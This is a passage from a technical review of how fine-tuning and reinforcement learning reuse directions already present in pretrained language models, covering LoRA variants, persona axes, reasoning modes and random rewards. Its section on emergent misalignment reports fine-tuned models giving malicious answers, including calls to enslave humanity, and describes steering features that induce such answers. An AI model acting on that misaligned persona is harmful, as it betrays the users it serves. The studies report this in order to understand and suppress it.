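| LoRA | 42.5% |
| LoRA with A frozen at its random start | 43.0% |
| MiLoRA | 18.0% |
| PiSSA | 0.2% |

PiSSA's collapse fits the idea that RLVR avoids leading directions. MiLoRA also collapses, which does not fit, because it starts at the opposite end of the spectrum, where RLVR should do well if the idea is right.

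Both variants also differ from LoRA in the size of their starting values. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix. A small gradient step of size η changes the product BA by approximately

−η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG)

In ordinary LoRA, B starts at zero, so the second term vanishes, whereas PiSSA has both terms, each multiplied by the singular values. If PiSSA starts on the leading direction of the toy matrix, which has a singular value of 3, a gradient along that direction changes the product six times as much as it would with A scaled to length 1 and B at zero. On Adam's first step, the change is about 3.5 times as large. PiSSA therefore takes much larger steps at the same learning rate.

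Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who include the lead author of *The Path Not Taken*, removed this difference in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*. They started A on either the leading or the weakest input directions, scaled each direction to length 1, and set B to zero. Both versions trained stably and beat ordinary LoRA on mathematics, so starting on leading directions is not enough to make RLVR collapse.

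The size of the starting values explains PiSSA's failure better than MiLoRA's. The weakest singular values are small, so by the formula above, MiLoRA should take small steps. Yet Zhang and colleagues measured larger gradients and a higher KL divergence in both methods than in LoRA.

They also found that trained adapters had most of their energy in the directions they started in. This would partly be true without any training, because they calculated the energy from the product BA, which in PiSSA and MiLoRA still contains the component taken from the pretrained matrix.

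LoRA with a frozen A may be the most informative row in the table. Each of its updates can respond to only 32 random input directions, about 2% of those available in most of the model's matrices, yet it did as well as ordinary LoRA. Training improved scores by only a few points, so small differences between methods mean little, but RLVR can evidently learn through randomly chosen input directions.

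### The same adapters under SFT

PiSSA and MiLoRA became popular because they seemed to beat LoRA under SFT. Yu and colleagues, for example, report that PiSSA averaged 89.8 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 88.5–88.6 for two versions of LoRA and 88.3 for full fine-tuning.

Part of this advantage may come from the training settings. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) reports that PiSSA beats MiLoRA when the batch size (the number of examples per training step) is large, but loses to it when the batch size is small. The original papers used settings that suited their own methods. Changing only the batch size shifted accuracy by more than 10%, and ordinary LoRA at its best batch size beat both variants in mathematics.

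Learning rates have a similar effect. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), variants that strengthen the gradients reaching the adapter did better than LoRA at small learning rates, but their advantage shrank as the rate approached the best one for LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of its variants. If a variant mainly makes each step larger, a higher learning rate can do the same for LoRA without changing its starting point.

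Another variant, EVA, initializes A with the input directions along which activations vary most. It matches the preference claim for activations more closely than PiSSA does, since PiSSA uses the singular values of the weights. The theory in the second section predicts that EVA will learn quickly, because a linear layer learns fastest from high-variance inputs. A fair test would compare EVA with an adapter initialized with low-variance directions, using the same initial scale for both and tuning each learning rate separately.

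### Swapping and freezing the pretrained basis

Yu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on different tasks reuses the same directions. They swapped singular vectors between BERT models fine-tuned on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another and classifying the sentiment of a review, but kept each model's singular values. Swapping the 30 leading vectors barely reduced accuracy and sometimes raised it.

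However, fine-tuning had hardly rotated these vectors, so the swap mostly exchanged nearly identical vectors. It would have had little effect no matter where the models had stored what they learned.

Their second experiment restricts learning itself. It freezes the singular vectors of W = UΣVᵀ and trains only a K × K block of coefficients M:

W′ = U(Σ + M)Vᵀ

M is zero outside the rows and columns of the K leading directions. It can strengthen those directions or connect the input side of one to the output side of another, but it can't introduce a new direction. Yu and colleagues used K = 300 in the last two blocks of the language model DeBERTa-v3-base, which left 0.36 million of its 184 million parameters (0.2%) to train.

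The restricted model averaged 86.7 on GLUE, 1.5 points below full fine-tuning. A method that trains only the model's bias terms (constants added to each layer's output) reached 86.2 with less than a third as many trainable parameters. The leading directions are therefore enough for most of what these tasks require, but the comparison gives little reason to think that training along them works better than other ways of training few parameters.

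Yu and colleagues also moved the trainable block to the middle and the weakest directions. This made only a modest difference, and they conclude that the number of directions matters more than which ones are trained. The experiment supports reuse, because every version worked within the pretrained basis, but offers little support for preference.

### Penalizing change in the leading block

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* takes the opposite approach and discourages changes to the leading directions. It adds a penalty to the SFT loss for each matrix:

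λ‖Uₖᵀ(W − W₀)Vₖ‖²

W₀ is the matrix before fine-tuning, Uₖ holds its k leading output directions, and Vₖ holds its k leading input directions. The penalty applies only to changes that connect a leading input to a leading output, so updates can still connect a leading input to a weak output, or a weak input to a leading output.

The experiments fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and on six other benchmarks, including science questions, safety and truthfulness. The table shows how the results changed with k in two of the models:

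| Protected directions k | Llama 8B, mathematics | Llama 8B, other | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 7B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.6 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 55.3 |
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 25.7 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 51.1 |
| 256 | 26.0 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 52.9 |
| 768 | 26.0 | 45.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| 2,048 | 24.0 | 43.0 | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| All | 18.2 | 41.1 | 37.1 | 55.2 |

With the default of 768 protected directions, the penalty did not lower mathematics scores and preserved more of the models' other abilities. The benefit was smaller when the researchers sampled four answers per question on the other benchmarks. There, models trained with the penalty scored higher than those trained with ordinary SFT by 0.1 points for Llama, 0.8 for Qwen 7B and 1.6 for Qwen 3B. Ordinary SFT had lowered Qwen 7B's score by 1.4 points and Qwen 3B's by 6.2. The advantage persisted after later reinforcement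 learning, when the protected models were 0.4–2.3 points ahead in mathematics and 1.1–1.4 points ahead on the other benchmarks.

The penalty is strong. When it covered every direction (last row), the Llama model gained only 0.6 points in mathematics instead of 8.1. When it covers 768 directions, it probably comes close to freezing the leading block, yet the model learned as much as under ordinary SFT. With 2,048 protected directions, which cover a quarter of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the model still made 79% of the usual gain. SFT therefore doesn't need to change the leading block much to learn this task.

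Ordinary SFT may still change that block more than others. In the first attention layer, a leading block with about 5% of the possible input–output connections contained about 20% of the squared gradient, four times what an even spread would give. This is direct evidence that SFT acts disproportionately on the block, but it comes from one layer, and 80% of the squared gradient lay outside the block.

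The experiments also lack a control that protects an equally large block of weaker directions. In Qwen 7B, performance on the other benchmarks rose steadily as the penalty covered more of each matrix. So forgetting could have fallen because the weights moved less, regardless of which directions the penalty protected.

### Random updates of the same size

Blocking or forcing a direction usually changes the size of the update too. Altaf kept the size fixed and changed only the directions. A random update cut a small Qwen base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 60% to about 5%. Adding the random update to the finished instruct model cut its accuracy from 64.5% to 11.9%.

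How harmful an update looks depends on the test. Altaf also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where higher perplexity means worse prediction. The random update raised perplexity from 18.1 to 33.1. Real post-training raised it to 50.1, even though it preserved the model's ability to solve mathematics problems.

This means that the directions of an update matter, but it doesn't show whether the leading directions are safe or dangerous, because a random update spreads over the whole matrix. The damage could come from the small part in the leading block or from the much larger part outside it. Adding random updates of equal size to each block separately would show which part causes the damage.

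Altaf also edited the real update. Halving its weaker directions, which held 59% of its energy, raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.6 points, within the margin of error. Shrinking the whole update evenly to the same final size raised accuracy by 3.4 points. On a harder science benchmark, similar edits seemed to reduce accuracy. On both benchmarks, the outcome didn't depend much on selecting directions by their strength in the update.

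### Where a model can learn and where it does

These experiments restricted training to leading directions, non-principal weights or random input directions, and the models usually still learned. Each success shows that a model can learn under that restriction, but not where it would have learned without it. Zhu and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat the success of training only non-principal weights as confirmation that ordinary RLVR works there. By the same reasoning, the success of the frozen random adapter would show that ordinary RLVR tends to learn along random directions.

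Failures are also hard to interpret when the methods share a learning rate. If a model prefers certain directions, it should learn faster along them, but the learning rate also affects how fast it learns. Zhu and colleagues tried three learning rates for PiSSA and LoRA, but the two methods may work best in different ranges. Tuning each method separately removes that unfairness, but it can hide a real preference, because a higher learning rate compensates for slow learning along a direction.

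A more informative experiment would train equal-sized blocks separately on the same task and measure how much the loss falls for a given movement of the weights. An unrestricted run from the same model would then show how much of the update falls in each block. If the loss falls fastest in the leading blocks, and those blocks also receive the largest share of the unrestricted update, both parts of the preference claim would hold for that model and task.

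## Character and values: do traits shift along axes the base model already has?

A base model can continue text written by a pirate, a tax adviser or a cult leader. Post-training makes it write by default as one helpful assistant. If the possible characters differ mainly along a few axes, and the assistant lies far out on the axis where they vary most, post-training would resemble a species diverging along gmax, the direction of greatest genetic variation in its traits.

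### A map of characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to develop a list of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and to write five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The questions included how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work.

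Another language model judged whether each answer adopted the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI), or not at all. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over the answers, separately for full and partial role-play, and dropped any group with fewer than ten answers. This left 377–463 role vectors per model. They subtracted the average role vector from each and extracted the principal components.

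It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was much the same in all three models, and the roles' scores on it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two of them. It runs from bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 240 character traits, the first component separated traits such as calm and methodical from others such as flippant and bitter.

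They then located the default Assistant, the character that answers when no prompt assigns a role. On a scale where the two most extreme roles on each component are at 0 and 1, the Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

The number of dimensions in this space depends on how much of the variance one wants to keep. *PersonaManifold* (2026) used about 2,000 personas that were more detailed, such as a conflict-averse pediatrician, and found that keeping 99% of the variance took 200–500 components. The space can have a few broad axes as well as many finer distinctions that each account for little variance.

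### How close this comes to divergence along gmax

Post-training could have shaped the instruct model's main axes, so Lu and colleagues also looked for them in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which is public. They ran the base model on the instruct model's answers and repeated the analysis. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the instruct model's, or angles of about 22°, 30° and 34°. The default Assistant again lay at one end of the first component.

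The base model did not generate any of this text. A pirate's answers differ from an analyst's in vocabulary, tone and subject, and any competent language model must represent those differences to predict the next word. The comparison therefore shows that the base model can distinguish the characters along similar axes, but not that the text it generates varies most along them.

Lu and colleagues also report that the base and instruct vectors for the same role had cosines above 0.99. These high values may come mostly from a part that all the role vectors share. If the shared part of each vector is ten times as long as the part specific to the role, the cosine is 0.99 even when the specific parts are perpendicular. The components are better evidence, because the researchers subtracted the average before computing them.

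The variance also depends partly on the study's design. In biology, G describes the individuals that a population actually contains. Here the researchers chose the roles, and a list of 275 office jobs would probably have given a different first component. Many roles also contributed two vectors, one from answers that abandoned the AI identity and one from answers that kept it, which built variation in resemblance to the Assistant into the data.

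The closest Lu and colleagues come to measuring the direction in which post-training moved the model is their Assistant Axis, the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all full role-play vectors. At the middle layer, the cosine between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in every model, so the component accounts for at least half of the axis's squared length, far more than chance would give. But both ends of the axis come from the same post-trained model, so it does not measure the change from the base model. To match Schluter's comparison of one species with another, the measurement would start from the characters that a base model produces without prompting.

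Even a strong result would apply only within persona space. On 18,777 answers from ordinary chats, the persona components accounted for 19–34% of the activation variance. Most of the rest probably reflects the answers' content and syntax, so the largest axis of character may not be among the largest axes of the model's activations.

There is better evidence that post-training reuses directions the base model already has. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from instruct models and steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B by adding it to their activations. The base models then completed sentences like "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. The axis already had a related meaning before post-training, and it seems to have become associated with being an AI later.

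### Traits that form early in pretraining

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it shows the opposite. According to Lu and colleagues, that work showed that these vectors can detect character changes caused by fine-tuning.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of four such traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Each checkpoint wrote its own text, which avoids the main weakness of the Gemma comparison. The researchers described a character called Alex in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet, and let the model continue the story instead of giving it instructions.

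Usable steering vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from these early checkpoints still steered the models after SFT, DPO and RLVR, although later vectors generally had larger effects. Post-training changed how strongly the models responded to steering. Steering towards evil or sycophancy became less effective mainly at the DPO stage, and RLVR had little further effect.

The directions changed during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Evidently, either the early vectors contained enough of the final direction to produce the trait, or several directions produce it. The results were similar in Apertus 8B, except that vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the instruct version.

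This is strong evidence for reuse but not evidence about preference, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not measure how much of the base model's variance lies along each trait. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) comes a little closer. It extracted vectors for 171 emotions from a base Gemma model. The first component explains 27% of the variance and runs from cheerful to terrified, and the second explains 13% and separates agitated from calm emotions. A base model can therefore have a few large axes of emotion, but nobody has shown that post-training moves models along them.

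*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when the standard method failed to extract a persona vector from a model, a vector taken from a related fine-tuned version could still work. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a direction for that trait.

### Drift during training on mathematics and code

Training can also change a model's character unintentionally. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* trained four instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, then tested them on 15 measures of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking. The table covers 60 combinations of model and measure. A result counts as unchanged if a statistical test places it within five percentage points of the starting model's score.

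| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, ignoring sign | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Changed | 18 | 3 |
| Unchanged | 32 | 47 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

SFT raised 28 of the 60 scores and lowered 30, and on average the changes were beneficial as often as harmful. This is hard to reconcile with a shift along a single axis from good to bad character. In the two models tested, a penalty on KL divergence reduced the average drift from 4.68 points to 2.29 at its strongest setting. It also undid some improvements, as expected from a penalty on any change.

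Changes in the distance between the models' activations for opposite examples of a concept correlated with changes in behaviour. The absolute correlations ranged from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. They may overstate the link, because they pool several checkpoints from the same training runs, and both the distance and the behaviour tend to change as a run continues.

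The measure also leaves out direction. If training moves two clusters of activations equally far in the same direction, the distance between them stays the same. A shrinking distance shows that a concept has become less distinct, but not whether the model moved along a main axis of the base model. Training also started from instruct models, whose axes already included the effects of earlier post-training.

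### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, including calls to enslave humanity. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a useful test because the training data specify so little of the change.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. One of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening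 it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

A competing explanation is that narrow training wears away what earlier safety training added. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that safe behaviour in many domains depends on shared directions, so suppressing them in one domain weakens safety in all those domains. This can't fully account for the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found about as much of it after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Both explanations could still apply to ordinary chat models.

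Reinforcement learning produced emergent misalignment too. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in a single domain. A reward is one number per answer, which is too little information to specify a broadly misaligned character, so that character probably came from the model itself. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training, although safety training had made little difference when GPT-4o was trained with SFT. This fits the theory in the second section that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already samples.

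*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened those for refusal and for identifying as an assistant. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

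The size of a feature's shift did not correlate with its effect under steering, and most of the 200 largest shifts in each direction had no apparent connection to safety. Random features from the same group almost never caused coherent misbehaviour. A score for overall drift along the base model's main axes could therefore miss the change in character entirely.

These features may even be a counterexample to preference. A feature for jailbreak attempts is presumably inactive on most text, so it should contribute little to the variance of a base model's activations. If so, emergent misalignment reuses a low-variance direction, like the hypothetical direction for verse in the first section. Measuring the variance along each feature in the base model would test this, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Vetter and colleagues report that measurement.

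### Do separate runs converge?

If the starting model determines the direction of change, different harmful datasets should move it in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues, who found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misbehaviour across models. Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the same attention heads were responsible. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each model, they ranked 368 heads by how far each head's output pushed the starting model towards the misalignment direction.

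Three heads were in the top five of all three models. Even if each top five were drawn at random from only the 96 heads in the same six layers, all three would share about 0.01 heads on average. But Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same set of answers, written by the medical model. The shared text could make the directions look alike, as with the two versions of Gemma.

The interventions don't depend on that similarity in the same way. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the starting model, and compared this with replacing random heads from the same layers:

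| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Copying the output of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another restored, on average, 59–119% of the heads' original effect on the second model's preference for misaligned answers. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, although these tests used only nine prompts.

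The convergence could come from the shared starting model or from similar training data, since all three datasets contain reckless advice. A stronger test would train different starting models on the same data and the same starting model on less similar data.

### Why a broad change can be easier than a narrow one

A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice and remain helpful otherwise. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that this narrow solution is harder to reach than general misalignment. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the general solution was more efficient and more stable.

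The two-output network from the second section shows how that can happen. Output 1 can stand for bad financial advice and output 2 for bad behaviour in general. When training raised output 1 by 1, output 2 rose too. To keep output 2 at zero, training would also have to lower weight 2 by 1.33, so the weights would move 1.67 times as far as they do when both outputs rise. In this network, the change that raises both outputs lies close to the kernel's leading direction.

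Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrower solution by repeating the training on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also behaved better on other questions. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the largest such advantage was about 2 points out of 100. Larger gaps appeared only on small sets of questions, where noise could produce them.

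The toy network predicts this null result. No schedule can make gradient descent lower weight 2 when nothing in the loss depends on output 2. A narrow solution may still exist, but training needs something to push the model toward it, such as a penalty for changes on unrelated prompts.

To test how much the model before fine-tuning determines the outcome, Zhang and colleagues also compared the harmlessness of the pretrained model's answers to each question with that of the answers after narrow fine-tuning. The average correlation was about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores explain roughly 9% of the differences between questions. Activations recorded on the questions alone, before the narrow fine-tuning, predicted 20–50% of the differences in the later scores. Some of this predictive power must come from the questions themselves, since almost any model is more likely to give a harmful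 answer when asked for help with a crime.

The training data also affect which questions a model misbehaves on, since the same model misbehaved on different questions after training on different datasets. The form of the data may matter as much as the content. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the misalignment features and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from them did. Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment with human-written chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, which are already in question-and-answer form. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more.

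Post-training appears to reuse a character the base model already has, but only if the training data present that character as the way to answer a user. The theory suggests that training favors the leading directions of the tangent kernel, but none of these studies measured that kernel.

### Is safety a separate direction?

If post-training installed safety along a few directions used only for safety, developers could protect those directions during later training. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. The researchers computed the leading singular directions of the weight update between each base model and its aligned version, then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics or harmful answers.

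The new updates did not concentrate in those directions. The share of their energy that fell there grew in proportion to the number of directions, just as it did for random ones. Yet the part that did fall there had an unusually large effect on behaviour, whether good or bad. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture with 20% harmful answers, then kept only the part of the update that lay in half of the directions:

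| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Random half | 52% | 1.68 |
| Leading half | 55% | 1.80 |
| All | about 60% | 2.16 |

The leading directions made the model both more capable and more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the update from training on harmful answers often overlapped more with the update from mathematics than with the one that had made the model safe. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and that no linear subspace contains only safety.

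That conclusion and the success of steering can both be correct, although they seem to conflict. Lu and colleagues prevented activations from falling below a set level along the Assistant Axis, which cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. They chose the settings using the same kinds of tests, so the true reduction may be smaller. A direction can control a behaviour even if it contains only part of that behaviour and also serves other purposes. Limiting activations in a running model is also a different operation from removing part of a weight update.

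Of the two claims, reuse and preference, the evidence on character mostly bears on reuse. Persona vectors from early pretraining still work after post-training, and training on narrow data brings out characters that the data never describe. The Assistant sits at the edge of the first persona component. This is the only result here that bears directly on preference, and it concerns variation among roles that researchers chose and a post-trained model acted out. Ponkshe and colleagues took the subspaces they tested from the post-training update, not from the base model's variance, so their negative result does not count against preference.

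## Reasoning: new ability or a shift to an existing mode?

Reinforcement learning can sharply raise a language model's mathematics scores. The model may have learned new ways to solve problems, or it may be using existing methods more often, which would be a form of reuse. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for reuse in models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and checked whether the gains depended on the directions of highest variance.

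### Training with thinking switched off

Qwen3 models have two modes, which use the same weights. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. With thinking switched off, the prompt contains an empty block where the reasoning would go, and the model answers directly.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics with GRPO, always with thinking mode off. They tested the models on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, except that the thinking-mode figures for length and reflection words cover all three sizes. Reflection words are expressions such as "wait" and "let me check".

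| | Thinking off, before training | Thinking off, after training | Thinking on, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 43% | 74% |
| Length in tokens | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Reflection words per answer | 1.3 | 13.0 | 120–130 |

To see whether the activations had also moved towards thinking mode, they ran the original model on the same text after each of the two prompts. The difference between the average activations is the thinking direction v. If δ is the average shift that training caused with thinking off, then

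α = (δ·v) / ‖v‖²

is the share of the gap between the modes that the model has crossed. It reached 0.56 in the 8B model, 0.40 in the 4B model and 0.21 in the 1.7B model. In the 8B model, the cosine between δ and v was 0.70, so v captures about half of the shift's squared length. The other half lies in other directions.

### Exchanging eight dimensions

A shift towards thinking mode could accompany the gain in accuracy without causing it. To test for causation, Zhu, Liu and colleagues exchanged part of the activations between the original and trained 8B models. One model writes an answer while the other reads the same tokens. At every token, and after every layer but the last, the writing model's activation h changes to

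h + QQᵀ(h′ − h)

where h′ is the other model's activation and the columns of Q are eight perpendicular directions. This replaces the part of h that lies along those directions and leaves the rest alone.

They compared three sets of eight directions. The first, the thinking subspace, contains v and the seven directions that capture most of the remaining token-by-token differences between the modes. The second contains the eight leading principal components of the original model's activations with thinking off, and the third is random. They computed the first two sets after dropping the first few tokens and rescaling every vector to the same length, because otherwise a single outlier token accounted for 99.8% of the total.

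| Directions exchanged | Trained model with original values | Gain removed | Original model with trained values | Gain transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | | 18.9% | |
| Thinking subspace | 24.4% | 75% | 30.0% | 50% |
| Eight leading components | 36.1% | 22% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Eight random directions | 41.7% | −3% | 21.1% | 10% |
| v alone | 36.1% | 22% | not run | |

Each accuracy comes from 180 answers, two per problem. The thinking subspace and the leading components differ by 21 correct answers in the first test, which is probably not due to chance. The 22% for the leading components represents only nine answers, so their true effect could be zero.

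If reinforcement learning worked mainly through the few directions of highest variance, exchanging those directions should have removed most of the gain. It didn't, which counts against the strictest version of preference. A weaker version could still hold, because the thinking subspace isn't low-variance. Depending on the layer, 8–22% of it lies within the eight leading components, compared with about 0.2% for random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions. The study doesn't report how much of δ lies along each component, so we can't tell whether drift rises with variance across all components.

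The exchange also shortened the trained model's answers from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. That would have removed the gain even if training had taught the model a new method that needs long answers. The transfer in the other direction is better evidence of reuse, because changing eight dimensions per layer gave the original weights half of the gain.

Removing the part of the weight update that writes directly into the thinking subspace, however, left accuracy unchanged, at about 43%. More than 99% of the shift along v came from the original weights acting on altered inputs. Zhu, Liu and colleagues note that this would be true of almost any small update to a large network, so it isn't evidence for reuse. But it does mean that an update can move activations along a direction while hardly writing to it directly.

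### Exaggerating the update

In another test, they multiplied the whole weight update by a constant c, without further training:

| c | Accuracy | Share of the gap crossed (α) | Answers that finished within 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.55 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 0.79 | 97% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.98 | 90% |
| 3 | 72% | 1.25 | 82% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.55 | 34% |

The exaggerated models also wrote the marker that ends a thinking block, although no block was open. The original model never did this in 1,260 answers with thinking off, but at c = 3 the marker appeared in 51% of answers. Across all the exaggerated models, the marker's median position was 91% of the way through the answer, almost the same as in thinking mode.

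Multiplying an update adds no information from new problems, so the rise from 43% to 72% is strong evidence that the original model already had the ability. Accuracy never exceeded the 74% that thinking mode reached, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't do better. Many answers at high c ran out of tokens, and the researchers tried different values of c on the same 90 problems.

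Adding v to one layer of the original model raised accuracy from 19% to 60%. At half that strength, the model used about as many reflection words as the trained model but scored only 29%, so more frequent reflection doesn't fully explain the trained model's gain.

### Why the reward favours thinking

The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. To find out why this reward moved the model towards thinking mode, Zhu, Liu and colleagues had the original 8B model answer each of 256 training questions 20 times. They scored each answer by how much more probability the model gave it after the thinking prompt than after the other prompt. Among answers to the same question, correct ones ranked on average 3 percentile points higher on this score than wrong ones.

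That difference is small, but it pushes every training step in the same direction. As the second section showed, selection also changes traits that covary with the favoured one, so rewarding correctness can increase resemblance to thinking mode as a side effect.

They then took one optimizer step from the original model and measured the change in α:

| How the step weighted the answers | Change in α |
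|---|---|
| Real advantages | +0.0075 |
| Correct answers only | +0.0072 |
| Wrong answers only | +0.0057 |
| Advantages shuffled within each group of answers | −0.0022 |
| All answers reinforced equally | +0.0006 |

All five steps change the weights by the same amount, so the differences come from direction alone. The shuffled step stands in for selection in a random direction. It should be equally likely to push the model towards or away from thinking mode, and the model's geometry determines the size of the push. In this one shuffle, the push was about 30% as large as the push from the real step. Many shuffles would show how far random steps usually move the model along v, and whether they move it further along v than along other directions.

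The exchange of activations was tested in only one model, and the shift towards thinking mode was much weaker in the smallest model. The experiments show that reinforcement learning reuses a direction that existed before it began, but Qwen3's developers had already trained these models to think, so that direction may be a product of earlier post-training.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that had not been through post-training, with rewards decided by a coin toss instead of a check on its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding selected wrong answers added 24.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse.

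Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any reliable gain must come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues identified one such behaviour, writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Its answers were correct 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracies stayed the same, this increase would add about 10 points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the gain. Starting every answer with a sentence about using Python added 15 points without any training.

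Training on random rewards resembles genetic drift. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards raise the probability of each kind of answer as often as they lower it. If this were pure drift between answers with and without code, and each run continued until only one kind remained, the average share of code across runs would stay at 65%. So 65% of runs would end with only code answers, at 61% accuracy, and 35% would end with none, at 28%. The average accuracy over all runs would still be 49.4%, so drift can produce large gains in some runs but not a reliable gain.

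Shao and colleagues saw something like this when they removed clipping, the rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Whether the model improved or declined then depended on the random seed. With clipping, random rewards consistently raised both accuracy and the use of code. If the limit is 20% of the current probability, a token at 50% can rise to 60% in one update, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry reinforces whatever the model already does often, and the 2026 revision of their paper presents it as the explanation for the effect of random rewards. In biological terms, this would be selection for whichever variant is already common, rather than drift.

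Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. Clipping does make answers less varied, but they find that reduced variety alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right, because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded.

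### The same rewards, two different models

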